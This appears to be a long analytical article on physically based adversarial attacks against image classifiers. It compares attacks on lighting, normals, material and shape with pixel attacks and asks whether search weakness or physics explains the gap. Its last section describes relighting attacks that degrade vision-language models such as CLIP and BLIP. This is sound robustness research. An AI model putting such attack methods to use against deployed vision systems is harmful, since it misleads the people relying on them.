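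Bands 4 and 6 have very little effect, so Basri and Jacobs could approximate matt shading with just the nine patterns in bands 0 to 2. According to *Variational Reflectance Estimation from Multi-view Images* (2017), nine coefficients capture over 99% of natural lighting. *On the well-posedness of uncalibrated photometric stereo under general lighting* (2019) gives about 87% for the first four. The table leads to similar figures for a single distant lamp shining on a matt ball, with 87.5% of the squared brightness in the first four patterns and 99.2% in the first nine.

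*SfSNet* (2017) writes the nine patterns out for a normal with components x, y and z. Leaving out fixed factors, the brightness of a pixel in one colour is

albedo × (c₁ + c₂x + c₃y + c₄z + c₅(3z² − 1) + c₆xz + c₇yz + c₈(x² − y²) + c₉xy)

The attacker controls the nine numbers c₁ to c₉, and everything else stays fixed. So any change the attacker makes to distant light changes the image of a matt object by very nearly its albedo times a quadratic function of the surface normal. Where the paint is nearly black, the albedo is so low that no ordinary change of light makes much difference.

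On the side of the mug, only five of the nine patterns are independent. The normals there are horizontal, so if the y axis points upwards, their y component is always 0 and three patterns disappear. Since x² + z² is then always 1, one more is a combination of the others. The vertical bands the attacker can produce are therefore combinations of just five smooth shapes in each colour.

Seeing an object from one side has a similar effect. Nine patterns for each of three colours give 27 numbers, but *Label Denoising Adversarial Network (LDAN) for Inverse Lighting of Face Images* (2017) reduces them to 18 for faces seen nearly from the front, because the visible part of a face covers only some of the possible normals.

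The attacker also cannot use a lamp to subtract light. Belhumeur and Kriegman described the images of a matt object under all possible distant lighting as a cone. The image under two lamps is the sum of the images under each, and doubling every lamp's strength doubles the image, but no lamp has negative strength. The attacker can therefore darken one side of the mug only by removing light that already falls there. *Toward Guaranteed Illumination Models for Non-Convex Objects* (2013) extends the analysis to objects with hollows, where one part can shade another or reflect light onto it.

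The nine-pattern limit is weaker for objects with hollows, because the shadow of a mug's handle can have a sharp edge. It is also weaker for glossy objects, because a glossy surface gathers light from a narrower range of directions and so blurs the panorama less. A shiny mug may show a recognisable reflection of a window. The renderer in the 2019 comparison could produce glossy materials. The number of lighting directions that made a real difference in that comparison was probably between 27 and 24,576, which would give a factor between 5 and 149 if the directions were random.

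A projector avoids the limit because its light varies from point to point on the surface. It can cast a pattern with sharp edges onto an object, almost as if the pattern were painted on.

At the other extreme, Liu, Tao and colleagues restricted lighting to what the sky can produce. Their skylight has three parameters, one for the haziness of the air and two angles for the position of the sun, and a published model converts these into the 49 coefficients. They still found adversarial examples, but report that these were harder to find and attribute this to the small number of parameters. They give no success rate. With three random directions, the factor for a 448 × 448 image would be 448. The successes must have come from skies that happened to suit the network's weaknesses, or from large changes to the image, which were possible because there was no pixel limit.

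The next table compares these cases. The dimensions it lists are upper limits, and the rows for normals assume that the object fills the image.

| What the attacker changes | Dimensions, at most | √(d/m) for random directions |
|---|---|---|
| Normals, under light of many colours | 401,408 | 1.2 |
| Normals, under one white lamp | 200,704 | 1.7 |
| Lighting, full panorama | 24,576 | 5 |
| Lighting, 49 coefficients per colour | 147 | 64 |
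| Material | 108 | 75 |
| Lighting, 49 per colour, matt object | 93 | 80 |
| Lighting, nine per colour | 27 | 149 |
| Skylight | 3 | 448 |

The ranking by dimension count agrees with the 2019 success rates. For normals, the predicted ratio is also about right on the two classifiers, where the measured ratio was nearly two. On CLEVR the measured ratio was above three, so the dimension count is a rough guide at best.

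### Varying only the number of dimensions

Normals, lighting and material differ in many ways besides their number of dimensions. In *Semantic Adversarial Attacks*, Joshi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2019) varied that number directly in an artificial experiment.

One experiment used one image of each handwritten digit from 0 to 9, shrunk to 10 × 10 pixels, with random noise added to make 500 samples. A small two-layer network classified test samples as 0 to 4 or 5 to 9 with 99.6% accuracy. The attacker could change each image only within a subspace of k dimensions out of 100. As k grew, the network's accuracy under attack fell.

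Joshi and colleagues compared this with a second attack, which broke the image down into k patterns and made each one stronger or weaker. That attack can only rescale what the image already contains, and it was less effective at every k. Both attacks became less effective when a further step set all negative pixel values to zero. Joshi and colleagues found it somewhat surprising that more complicated transformations made for weaker attacks, and left the explanation to later work. A renderer similarly multiplies light by albedo and sets values to zero where a surface faces away from the lamp, so the result may also apply to renderers, though they did not test one.

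They also proved a limit on the damage, for a much simpler case. There are two classes, each a round cloud of points with spread σ, and a linear classifier separates them. The attacker works within k dimensions and can change no pixel by more than ε. The share of points for which a successful attack exists is then at most

exp( −(a − k · c · ε)² / 2σ² )

Here *a* measures how well the classifier's weights align with the true difference between the classes, and *c* combines two factors that depend on how the subspace lies relative to the pixels and the weights. The bound applies when *k* · *c* · ε ≤ *a*. With invented values of *a* = 3, σ = 1 and *c* · ε = 0.1, the bound is about 1% for *k* = 0, 14% for *k* = 10 and 61% for *k* = 20. In practice *c* can change with *k*, so these figures only show the general trend.

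Because this is an upper bound, it guarantees that an attacker with few dimensions can do little harm when the other factors are favourable, but not that an attacker with many dimensions will succeed. Joshi and colleagues call the analysis "stylized and not directly applicable to deep neural classifiers". They see the same trend when they attack photographs of faces through attributes such as age, although they write in one sentence that attacks on single attributes are stronger, which contradicts their results.

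### Every rendered image is also made of pixels

Suppose a scene attack succeeds, and the image it produces differs from the original by no more than the pixel budget. A pixel attacker with the same budget could produce the same image by setting each pixel value directly. Every successful r(X + ΔX) within the budget is therefore also some Y + ΔY that the pixel attacker can reach. Zeng and colleagues accordingly describe adversarial examples that correspond to physical changes as a "subset" of all adversarial examples. This argument does not assume linear classifiers, random directions or small changes.

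So with the same budget and a perfect search, a scene attack can at best succeed as often as a pixel attack. This limit doesn't determine how large the gap will be, because even a small subset of image changes may include a successful one for nearly every picture, as the subset reachable by changing surface normals seems to.

Both conditions are necessary. If the budget limits how far the lamp may move instead of how much the pixels may change, a scene attack can produce images outside the pixel attacker's budget. The comparison must also concern a single image. In the *Tex3D* robot-arm experiment, the adversarial texture beat the flat patch once the view changed. This is consistent with the argument because the attacker could not rewrite the patch for each new view.

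Whether the search was perfect is harder to check, and the reverse test gives a reason to doubt it. Zeng and colleagues looked for scene parameters that would reproduce a pixel attack. The geometry ruled out an exact match in nearly every case, but not a partial one. Under white light, surface normals control about one of the three colour dimensions of each pixel on the object, so they should be able to reproduce perhaps a third of a random pixel pattern there, measured by its squared size. Yet the mismatch hardly shrank during the search.

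## Is the gap due to physics or to weak search?

Like the reverse test, a failed attack on a scene doesn't show whether physics or weak search is responsible. There may be no scene within the limits that renders to an image that fools the model, or there may be one that a better algorithm could find.

A successful attack proves that a fooling scene exists for that picture, but a failed attack may have missed one. The success rates that Zeng and colleagues measured are therefore lower bounds on how often such scenes exist. Their lighting attack fooled ResNet-34 on 14.16% of the pictures, so adversarial lighting exists for at least that share. The true share can't exceed the share that pixel attacks can fool, because a pixel attacker can copy any rendered image within the budget. The pixel attack succeeded almost every time, so this upper bound is close to 100%.

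### The settings of the 2019 attack

In the gradient experiment, each attack ran for 120 steps. Each step used only the sign of each slope and moved each number by a fixed amount: 0.002 for pixels, 0.003 for lighting and material, and 0.004 for normals. The attack also used momentum, which kept 90% of the previous movement, so repeated moves in one direction built up speed.

The pixel attack needed very few of the 120 steps. If its learning rate applies to pixel values between 0 and 1, the first step changes every colour value by about half a brightness level, giving a p of about 3.5 thousandths. The pixel attack's average p on ResNet-34 was 5.1 thousandths, so a typical attack probably ended after one or two steps. Zeng and colleagues report that pixel attacks often succeeded very quickly and that scene attacks were much slower, especially those on lighting and material. The 120-step limit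 therefore restricted the scene attacks more.

The cap of 18 levels per pixel almost never took effect. On ResNet-34, an attack on normals exceeded it at an average of 6.3 pixels out of 200,704, a lighting attack at 1.6 and a material attack at none. Zeng and colleagues counted these pixels to show that enforcing the cap had little influence on the attacks. But the counts also mean that the failed attacks could have changed the pixels further. Nearly all the material attacks failed without pushing a pixel past the cap in 120 steps, so they either ran out of steps or got stuck. The 3.43% success rate for material therefore shows how often 120 small steps fool the network, and a full search of material changes within the cap might succeed much more often.

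This also casts some doubt on Zeng and colleagues' view that the limit on image change held back the material attacks on CLEVR. The limit never affected the material in the ResNet-34 attacks, so the small steps, rather than the limit, may have held back the attacks on CLEVR too.

The choice of pictures also widened the gap. For each category, Zeng and colleagues took the five correctly labelled pictures on which ResNet-34 was most confident, then dropped those that AlexNet got wrong. When a network is confident, the correct label has a large lead that the attacker must overcome. As an invented example, suppose a pixel attacker needs a p of 0.001 for each unit of lead, a lighting attacker needs 0.005, and the lighting search never gets beyond a p of 0.03. With a lead of 4, the attackers need 0.004 and 0.02, and both succeed. With a lead of 10, they need 0.01 and 0.05, and only the pixel attacker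 succeeds. Selecting pictures on which the network is confident can therefore turn a difference in the p required into a difference in success rate. The scene attacks would probably have succeeded more often on ordinary pictures.

Zeng and colleagues concede in their supplement that attacks on the scene could succeed more often "with a more powerful optimizer". They suggest that scene attacks are slow because most of them change several pixels at once, which makes the optimiser's task harder. If so, the coupling of pixels both rules out some image changes and makes the remaining ones harder to find. The success rates can't show how much each effect contributes.

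### Why slopes can mislead in a scene

Pixels all have the same unit and the same cap, so changing each by the same amount is a sensible way to use the perturbation budget. Scene parameters, however, differ enormously in how much they change the image.

Suppose two lamps light different parts of the mug. One step on lamp A changes its part by 10 brightness levels and lowers the "mug" score by 1. One step on lamp B changes its part by 1 level and lowers the score by 0.5. If both lamps move in equal steps, lamp A reaches the cap of 18 levels after 1.8 steps, when the score has fallen by 2.7. Using the whole budget on both parts would take 1.8 steps on lamp A and 18 on lamp B, and the score would fall by 10.8. An attack with equal steps can reach the same score by holding lamp A at its cap while it continues to change lamp B, but only if it has enough steps left.

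For a linear classifier and a fixed p, the best small change to the scene has the direction

ΔX = −(JᵀJ)⁻¹ Jᵀw

J is the Jacobian from the previous section, Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns swapped, and w is the list of pixel weights. Jᵀw is the ordinary gradient with respect to the scene parameters. Multiplying it by (JᵀJ)⁻¹ corrects for how strongly each parameter changes the image and for overlaps between parameters. (If two parameters have exactly the same effect, the attacker has to drop one first.) With this correction, the image moves in the direction −Pw, the best direction that rendering allows. Zeng and colleagues used only the signs of Jᵀw. The corrected step is easy to compute for the 108 material numbers, so this weakness comes from the search algorithm.

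Moving an object creates another problem, because pixel values can jump when surfaces start or stop hiding one another. Liu, Tao and colleagues ignored these jumps when they calculated slopes, arguing that they don't matter for infinitely small changes. The attack in Blender estimated slopes by nudging each number up and down by 0.0001. If such a nudge makes one pixel on the mug's edge switch from white glaze to dark background, a change of 0.8, the estimated slope for that pixel is 0.8 / 0.0002 = 4,000. If no edge pixel switches, the estimate misses the edge's movement. Renderers reduce this noise by averaging several samples per pixel, but some remains.

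Liu, Tao and colleagues also criticise the renderer that Zeng and colleagues used to compute gradients in 2019. They describe it as a neural network that learned to imitate image formation, and argue that imperfect learning makes its gradients inaccurate. This is a fair objection to learned renderers, but it doesn't seem to apply here, because Zeng and colleagues' renderer calculates each pixel with a fixed formula. Its gradients should therefore be exact for its simplified physics.

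Liu, Tao and colleagues report that the 2019 attack took 12 minutes on average to find an adversarial example, while theirs took a few seconds and usually fewer than 10 steps. An attacker with a fast renderer can try more steps and more starting points in the same time.

### Searching without slopes

Even an exact gradient gives only the direction in which the model's error rises fastest from the current scene parameters. If the error has many small peaks, an attack that follows the gradient from a single starting point can end at a low peak.

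Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, measured how much this matters when an attacker rotates and shifts a flat picture. They allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to about a tenth of the picture's width. An attack therefore had three numbers to choose, and they compared three ways of choosing them:

- a gradient search that took 200 steps from a random start
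- ten random tries, keeping the most damaging
- a grid of 5 × 5 shifts and 31 rotations, 775 combinations in all

The table shows the accuracy that remained for networks with standard training. MNIST contains handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 tiny photographs, and ImageNet larger ones.

| Search | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 99.31% | 92.62% | 75.96% |
| Gradient, 200 steps | 79.84% | 62.69% | 63.12% |
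| Worst of 10 random tries | 73.32% | 20.13% | 47.83% |
| Grid of 775 | 26.02% | 2.80% | 31.42% |

The gradient search caused only 27% to 33% of the drop in accuracy that the grid did, and ten random tries did better than the gradient search on all three datasets. On ImageNet, the gradient search fooled the network on about 17% of the correctly labelled pictures and the grid on about 59%, so using the gradient search alone would have understated how many pictures were vulnerable.

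The difference between the gradient search and the grid search was even larger for an ImageNet network trained on randomly rotated and shifted pictures. Its accuracy was 66.05% after the gradient search, slightly higher than the 65.96% it scored on untouched pictures. The grid search cut its accuracy to 32.90%.

Inaccurate gradients can't explain this, because Engstrom and colleagues used a differentiable implementation of rotation and translation. When they plotted the loss against the angle and the shift, they found many low peaks and, on MNIST, large flat regions. They contrast this with pixel attacks, where earlier work had found that gradient methods consistently reach a high loss. Comparing pixel and scene attacks using the same gradient method may therefore favour the pixel attacks.

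A grid search can also miss a fooling angle that lies between two grid points. *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019) reports that, for the same kind of attack, a finer grid of 7,500 transformations lowered accuracy only slightly further. This suggests that the coarser grid had already found most of the vulnerable pictures.

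Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Strike (with) a Pose*, moved and rotated 3D objects, which is closer to an attack on a real scene. They tried to make the classifier Inception-v3 give a chosen wrong label to each of 30 models of vehicles and street objects. For each object, they picked 50 target labels that a random search had already produced. Random search then hit the target in 78% of trials. Gradient search hit it in 92% of trials when the gradients were estimated by finite differences, and in 32% when they came from a differentiable renderer.

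Alcorn and colleagues found the differentiable renderer's gradients "surprisingly noisy". They also warn that the renderer produced lower-quality images and that the 32% isn't directly comparable with the other two figures. Still, the 92% shows that gradients can help even when the search space has many local optima. Each gradient search started from the best of 300 random poses, so it had already avoided many of the poor optima. Zeng and colleagues started every attack from the original scene, although they could have tried several random starting points within the pixel budget.

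### Five poses against five steps

*Analyzing and Improving Neural Networks by Generating Semantic Counterexamples through Differentiable Rendering* (Jain, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) compared gradient attacks with sampling on rendered objects from ShapeNet, the collection Zeng and colleagues also used. The gradient attacks took five steps and changed both the pose and the shape of the object, while the sampling changed only the pose. Jain and colleagues drew five poses for each picture and, if any fooled the network, kept the one it mislabeled most confidently.

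They sampled from a wide range of ±0.75 radians (about 43 degrees) and a narrow one of ±0.3 radians (about 17 degrees). Halton sampling uses a fixed sequence that spreads points more evenly than independent random draws. The table shows the remaining accuracy of two networks, as reported in the revised 2020 version.

| Search | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 98.6% | 99.7% |
| Best gradient attack | 48.5% | 46.8% |
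| Random, wide range | 58.2% | 52.0% |
| Halton, wide range | 27.4% | 38.3% |
| Random, narrow range | 83.0% | 74.9% |
| Halton, narrow range | 75.7% | 79.3% |

On both networks, five Halton poses from the wide range lowered accuracy more than the best gradient attack did. When the gradient attacks on VGG-16 changed only the pose, as the sampling did, the best of them left accuracy at 54.3%, twice as high as wide Halton sampling left it.

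The comparison is still uneven because the searches had different ranges. One gradient attack on VGG-16 moved the pose by 0.15 per step, so in five steps it could go as far as the wide sampling range. Another had a limit of 1.0, and the most damaging one penalized distance but set no fixed limit. Range also greatly affected sampling, since narrow Halton sampling did much less damage than the gradient attacks.

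These results should also be read with caution because random and Halton sampling drew the same number of poses from the same range, yet their results on VGG-16 differ by 31 percentage points. The paper's appendix describes both as Halton sampling, so it isn't clear how the two methods differed. Jain and colleagues call sampling inefficient because it needs five tries per picture, but their gradient attacks also rendered the object at each of five steps and had to compute gradients as well.

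### Lighting may be easier to search than pose

The evidence against gradient search comes from attacks that rotate and move objects. Changing the light in a panorama is an easier problem for gradient search because, with shape and material fixed, the renderer computes each pixel as a weighted sum of the light intensities. A lighting attack is then a pixel attack restricted to a flat slice of the image space. Gradient methods work well on pixels, and this restriction adds no discontinuities, although the search could still get stuck at a poor local maximum.

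Liu, Tao and colleagues found that lighting chosen using gradients fooled a classifier more often than random lighting with the same limit on each coefficient. In a 2025 comparison, Liu, Ruan and colleagues also found that searched lights worked better than random ones. Neither study shows how close its search came to the worst possible light.

Other methods don't use gradients. An evolution strategy tests a group of candidate settings and moves the group towards those that mislead the network most. *Affine-Invariant Robust Training* (2020) uses this approach for spatial changes to 2D images, because gradient methods fail there in practice. *In-distribution adversarial attacks on object recognition models using gradient-free search* (2021) applies it to cameras and lights in rendered scenes. The search fooled a ResNet18 by changing the lighting in 42% of cases, with an average change of 6.52%.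 That success rate is about three times the 14.16% from 2019, but better search can't explain the whole increase. The 2021 search could use any lighting from the range in the training images, whereas the 2019 attack had a pixel cap, and the networks and scenes also differed.

Jain and colleagues got the opposite result. Changing the lighting didn't affect accuracy at all. Their attacks took only five steps, so weak search could again be the reason, or their networks may have been insensitive to lighting.

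For lighting and material, the most likely weakness in the 2019 search is that it took only a few steps, all small and equal in size. Moving edges and estimated slopes also made the Blender attack's search harder. But its penalty on image change kept it close to the original scene, and one successful attack turned a cap by only half a degree. A range that small probably contains far fewer peaks than the 60-degree range in Engstrom and colleagues' experiment, so their result may overstate how much the Blender attack missed.

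### A test that would decide it

Trying nearly every lighting condition within a fixed pixel budget would show whether the gap is due to physics or to weak search. This is feasible if the lighting has only a few parameters.

Take a matt object under white light, and let the attacker control the ambient light and the three coarsest directional patterns, four numbers in total. Every possible picture is then a weighted sum of four basis pictures, one for each pattern, so the renderer has to run only four times per object. A change of lighting stays within the budget if, at every pixel,

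|Δc₁B₁ + Δc₂B₂ + Δc₃B₃ + Δc₄B₄| ≤ 18/255

B₁ to B₄ are the values of the basis pictures at that pixel, and Δc₁ to Δc₄ are the changes in the four numbers. These conditions, together with the rule that no light can be negative, define one connected region without holes, which a grid can cover.

With 21 values for each number, the grid has 194,481 points per picture, or about 45 million for 233 pictures. A computer that classifies 1,000 images per second would finish in about 13 hours. A finer grid on some of the pictures would show whether the first grid had missed many successful attacks. Running the 2019 gradient attack and a pixel attack on the same pictures with the same cap would then split the gap in two. If, to use invented success rates, the pixel attack fooled the network on 99% of the pictures, the grid on 40% and the gradient attack on 14%, then 59 percentage points would be due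 to the restricted lighting and 26 to weak search. Repeating the test on randomly chosen pictures would show how much choosing confidently classified pictures had added to the gap.

Nine numbers would describe the light on a matt object almost completely. But a grid with only ten values for each number would have a billion combinations per picture, and the same computer would need more than seven years to test all 233 pictures. An evolution strategy with many restarts would have to replace the grid. Researchers could first run this strategy on the four-number problem and compare its results with the grid's to see how many vulnerable pictures it misses.

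Better renderers would allow similar tests on more realistic scenes. Redner, which Jain and colleagues used, provides gradients for the camera, shape, material and lighting. Hull and colleagues point to newer methods that they say attack researchers have yet to explore fully, such as Gaussian Splatting, which builds a differentiable model of a real scene from photographs. Such a model of a real mug could replace the simplified one, but the search would still need many starting points because the gradients would lead only to the nearest peak.

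## Does the gap remain when larger, visible changes are allowed?

Lighting attacks would be at a disadvantage in the 2019 comparison even with a perfect search, because a cap of 18 brightness levels per pixel allows only small changes to the lamp. Suppose an attacker makes the lamp over the mug 10% brighter. A pixel of white glaze at level 200 rises to 220, which exceeds the cap. If the mug fills the picture and its average level is 150, p is about 0.102, twenty times the average for the pixel attack on ResNet-34. The new picture still looks like an ordinary photograph of a mug in slightly better light.

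Zeng and colleagues measured every attack by how much it changed the image's pixels, because scene parameters have no common unit. Limiting that change also helped keep the correct answers the same.

Liu, Tao and colleagues grant that a limit on pixel changes is simple and requires no knowledge of how images form, but they object that it has "no security motivation attached", because changes in real light and objects don't resemble small independent changes to pixels. Yang and colleagues add that someone watching a camera feed never sees the unaltered picture, so a large change can pass unnoticed if the result looks natural.

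### Limiting the scene instead of the pixels

Liu, Tao and colleagues proposed limiting the scene parameters themselves, and called the set of allowed scenes a parametric norm-ball. In their test, no lighting coefficient could change by more than 0.1, and no point on an object's surface could move by more than 0.002 along any axis. They generated 10,000 adversarial lights and 10,000 adversarial shapes and compared them with random changes under the same limits. The adversarial changes fooled the classifier more often than the random ones for both lighting and shape. Random changes of shape fooled it 17.5% of the time.

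A random success rate of 17.5% suggests that the shape limit is fairly loose, since more than one random change in six worked without any search. The lighting limit is loose too, at least by the standard of the 2019 pixel cap. In Liu, Tao and colleagues' formula for matt surfaces, raising the coefficient of the ambient light by an amount u brightens a pixel by

0.886 × albedo × u

With an albedo of 0.8 and the full u of 0.1, this comes to 0.071, or 18 levels out of 255 if the renderer's brightness values run from 0 to 1 as pixel values do. Changing a single coefficient can therefore use up the entire 2019 budget at every pixel of a pale object. Changing all the coefficients together can move some pixels by more than 50 levels.

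The shape limit allows triangles to tilt more on a finer mesh. If one corner of a triangle moves a distance s at right angles to the surface, the triangle tilts by roughly s / h radians, where h is the distance from that corner to the opposite edge. Liu, Tao and colleagues refined their meshes to more than 10,000 corners. On a ball one unit across, 10,000 corners make about 20,000 triangles with an h of roughly 0.0165, so a shift of 0.002 tilts a triangle by about 7 degrees. With four times as many corners, h halves and the same shift tilts a triangle by about 14 degrees.

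On a real mug 10 centimetres wide, a shift of this relative size would be a fifth of a millimetre. Nobody would notice that as a change of shape, but a tilt of 7 degrees could darken a patch by about 8% if the patch started at 30 degrees to the lamp. So a parameter limit is also partly arbitrary, because a finer mesh gives the attacker more power under the same limit.

Liu, Tao and colleagues also support their argument with pictures that show lighting and shape attacks next to pixel attacks with the same largest pixel change, set at 0.12, 0.53 or 0.82 of the full range. At 0.82, or 209 levels out of 255, the relit and reshaped objects still look realistic, but the pixel attack has visibly ruined the image.

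This is good evidence that the largest pixel change is a poor measure of realism, but weaker evidence about which attack is stronger, because a pixel attacker doesn't need such a large change. In 2019, the pixel attack fooled ResNet-34 almost every time by changing colour values by about 0.3% of the range. Even the smallest of the three sizes, about 31 levels, is well above the 2019 cap.

Visible changes to a scene can cause confident errors. One classifier labelled a banana correctly with 99% confidence, but after Liu, Tao and colleagues reshaped the banana, it gave the label "slug" with 91% confidence. Relighting had a milder effect in their examples. A T-shirt that the classifier had recognised with 86% confidence got 28% for "miniskirt" and 21% for "t-shirt" after relighting.

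### Attacks on shape and texture without a pixel cap

Xiao, Yang and colleagues, in *MeshAdv*, which also appeared at CVPR in 2019, dropped the pixel cap and used a penalty instead. Their attack changes either the shape of an object or its texture, while the light and the camera stay fixed. For shape, it tries to minimise

error on the target label + λ × Σ ‖Δvᵢ − Δv_q‖²

Δvᵢ is the movement of one corner of the mesh, Δv_q is the movement of a neighbouring corner, and the sum covers all neighbouring pairs. The penalty is small for a smooth bulge and large for a spike. The weight λ sets how much smoothness matters. Xiao and colleagues chose it in five rounds of search with 1,000 steps each, while the 2019 gradient attack used 120 steps in total.

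Xiao and colleagues used seven kinds of object, including aeroplanes, chairs and bottles, each with 72 combinations of camera and light. They kept only combinations in which the networks recognised the unaltered object. They then tried to make the networks classify each picture as each of the other six classes. These targeted attacks are harder than the untargeted ones in the 2019 comparison.

| What the attacker changed | Network | Success, average target | Success, hardest target |
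|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | DenseNet | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Shape | Inception-v3 | 99.8% | 98.6% |
| Texture | DenseNet | 99.8% | 98.6% |
| Texture | Inception-v3 | 100.0% | 100.0% |

No pixel attack could do much better than this, so the gap in success rate has closed here. It is harder to tell whether a gap remains in the size of the change, because Xiao and colleagues ran no pixel attack for comparison. They measured shape changes by roughness, which doesn't convert into p. For texture, the root-mean-square change in colour for the average target was 0.011 on DenseNet and 0.013 on Inception-v3. These values are close to the p of 0.009 to 0.011 for normals in 2019, although they average over the triangles of the mesh instead of the pixels.

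Like normals, shape and texture give the attacker thousands of values to adjust, each affecting a small part of the image. The near-perfect success rates are therefore consistent with the strong 2019 result for normals. They don't show that attacks on lighting or gloss would succeed as often if the cap were removed.

### Can a real surface have the edited normals?

Xiao and colleagues object that Zeng and colleagues edited normals on a flat image under a fixed camera, which "may also produce implausible shapes". A normal has two free angles at each pixel but a surface has only one height, so neighbouring normals must be consistent with one another to form a surface.

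Imagine an ant walking round a tiny square on the side of the mug. Its climbs and descents must add up to zero, because it ends where it began. If an attacker edits the normals so that the sum comes to a tenth of a millimetre, no continuous surface has those normals. In symbols, if a and b are the slopes of the surface in the x and y directions, they must satisfy

∂a/∂y = ∂b/∂x

An attack that edits each normal independently has nothing to enforce this rule and will usually break it.

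The objection holds for the normals themselves but matters less for the pictures. Under a single white lamp from one side, a pixel's brightness changes only when the surface tilts towards or away from the lamp. For small changes, an attacker could therefore set the heights along lines running in the lamp's direction, choosing each step to get the tilt they want and accepting whatever sideways tilt results. A real surface could then produce nearly the same picture as the impossible normals, though the steps might add up to a visible bump along some lines.

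The *MeshAdv* results support this view. Xiao and colleagues moved the corners of a mesh, so the normals always belonged to a real surface, and the attack still succeeded almost every time. The corners that moved most tended to lie on edges and other sharply curved parts close to the camera. Xiao and colleagues explain that moving a corner there greatly changes the normals and therefore the shading.

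Xiao and colleagues also criticise the lighting attack by Liu, Tao and colleagues because people can see the change. They want attacks that people barely notice, while Liu, Tao and colleagues require only that the picture look natural. Strong evening light through a window, for example, looks natural but is easy to notice.

### Faces with a different nose

A comparison by Joshi and colleagues seems to show a restricted attack beating a common pixel attack. The comparison uses no renderer or 3D scene, so it applies to scene attacks only by analogy. The restricted attack uses a Fader Network, a neural network that redraws a photograph of a face with chosen attributes, such as age or eyeglasses, strengthened or weakened. The target classifier labels faces as male or female, and its accuracy is 99.7% according to the main text but 95.6% according to an appendix.

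Joshi and colleagues attacked 500 photographs by following gradients through the classifier and the Fader Network back to the attribute settings. For comparison, they tried ten random settings per photograph and kept the most damaging one. The table shows some of the resulting accuracies. The last row uses AttGAN, a different redrawing network.

| Attributes the attacker could change | Gradient attack | Worst of 10 random settings |
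|---|---|---|
| Eyeglasses | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Age | 35.0% | 96.0% |
| Nose shape | 14.0% | 90.0% |
| Age, chubbiness and pale skin | 1.0% | 81.0% |
| Eyeglasses, age, pale skin, moustache and hair colour (AttGAN) | 70.4% | 32.8% |

In the last row, ten random guesses did far more damage than the gradient search, so the search missed many successful settings. In the other rows, the gradient search did much better than chance.

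Joshi and colleagues then ran pixel attacks on the same classifier. The Carlini-Wagner attack, whose error measure they had adapted for their own method, cut accuracy to 0%. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats the fast gradient sign step and pulls the image back inside the pixel budget after each step, left accuracy at 26.2%. A single fast gradient sign step left it at 91.6%. Changing three attributes left accuracy at 1%, within a point of the strongest pixel attack and far below the other two.

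But the pixel budget was very large. To make the comparison fair, Joshi and colleagues set it to 1.74, the largest pixel change that any of their multi-attribute attacks had made. Their pixel values ran from −1 to 1, so 1.74 is 87% of the range, or about 222 levels out of 255. With this budget, an attacker can set any pixel, whatever its original value, to anything between −0.74 and 0.74. That is enough to replace the whole photograph with a picture of someone else at about three quarters of normal contrast.

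A pixel attack that fails under such a budget has failed to search properly. The three-attribute attack fooled the classifier on about 99% of the photographs, and all its images lay within the budget, so successful pixel changes existed for at least those photographs. PGD still missed about a quarter of them. The single-step attack was even less likely to succeed, because it made one huge jump using slopes measured at the original image, which poorly predict how the classifier behaves so far away.

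The 26.2% is therefore weak evidence of how pixel attacks compare with attribute attacks. The Carlini–Wagner attack is a fairer comparison, and it beat the attribute attack by one point, the largest lead possible. Joshi and colleagues write that restricting an attacker to a few attributes makes attacks less effective, at least when both attacks optimise the same error measure.

### Relighting attacks on vision-language models

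Two attacks from 2025 use IC-Light, a diffusion model (the kind of network behind many image generators) that redraws a photograph under different light. Both target vision-language models, which connect pictures with text, and neither limits how much a pixel may change.

Liu, Ruan and colleagues call their method the Illumination Transformation Attack. It relights a photograph with three virtual lights, each described by four numbers. An evolution strategy searches over all 12 numbers, trying 20 settings per round for up to 200 rounds, so it relights each photograph at most 4,000 times. One penalty discourages images that differ too much from the original, as measured by LPIPS. This measure compares a neural network's internal responses to the two images, and it matches human judgement better than pixel differences do. A second penalty keeps the lights apart.

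The table gives the accuracy of four CLIP models on 300 photographs. GPT-4o rated how natural the images looked on a four-point scale, and the untouched photographs averaged 3.65.

| Model | Untouched | Random lights | Searched lights | Naturalness, searched lights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP | 97% | 71% | 46% | 2.11 |
| Meta-CLIP | 98% | 81% | 64% | 2.15 |
| EVA-CLIP | 98% | 93% | 84% | 2.17 |
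| OpenAI CLIP | 93% | 67% | 51% | 2.15 |

The searched lights lowered naturalness scores by about a point and a half on a four-point scale, though Liu, Ruan and colleagues describe the naturalness of their images as high. On OpenCLIP, the images scored the same for naturalness as those from an earlier attack that casts artificial shadows. Random lights looked more natural on every model but were less effective as attacks, so the search seems to have succeeded partly by making the images look less natural.

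They also gave the altered photographs to models that write captions and answer questions, without running a new search against them. LLaVA-1.5 answered 68% of the questions correctly on untouched photographs, 59% with random lights and 48% with searched lights. OpenFlamingo answered 45%, 40% and 19% correctly under the same three conditions.

LightD, an attack by Yang and colleagues, relights a photograph using IC-Light, guided by a lighting image. ChatGPT suggests the lighting image's initial colours, then gradients are used to refine those colours and, after that, the image's pixels. Yang and colleagues try to keep the relit photograph's CLIP representation close to the original's. They tested the attack on 1,000 photographs from each of several collections. On MSCOCO photographs, BLIP's accuracy at answering questions fell from 86.5% to 58.3%, and BLIP2's fell from 56.8% to 40.3%.

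CIDEr, a score for how well a caption agrees with captions written by people, fell from 1.094 to 0.211 for the model CLIPCap and from 1.330 to 0.811 for BLIP2. ChatGPT's suggestions added little to the attack's strength, since starting from random colours gave BLIP2 a nearly identical score of 0.829.

Yang and colleagues measured naturalness with NIQE, a program that estimates an image's quality without comparing it to the original. Lower scores mean better quality. In the captioning test on CLIPCap, the relit photographs scored 8.650, better than the 9.530 of the untouched ones. On BLIP, the attack worsened the score from 5.788 to 9.783. Scores this inconsistent can't show whether a person would find the lighting plausible.

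Neither paper's main comparison includes an ordinary pixel attack or a photograph that IC-Light has redrawn under its original light. Without the redrawn photograph, some of the damage could come from the redrawing itself. This matters most for the random lights, which did damage without any search.

### What the choice of limit does to the ranking

The six studies differ in what they limit, and only two of them allow a direct comparison with pixels.

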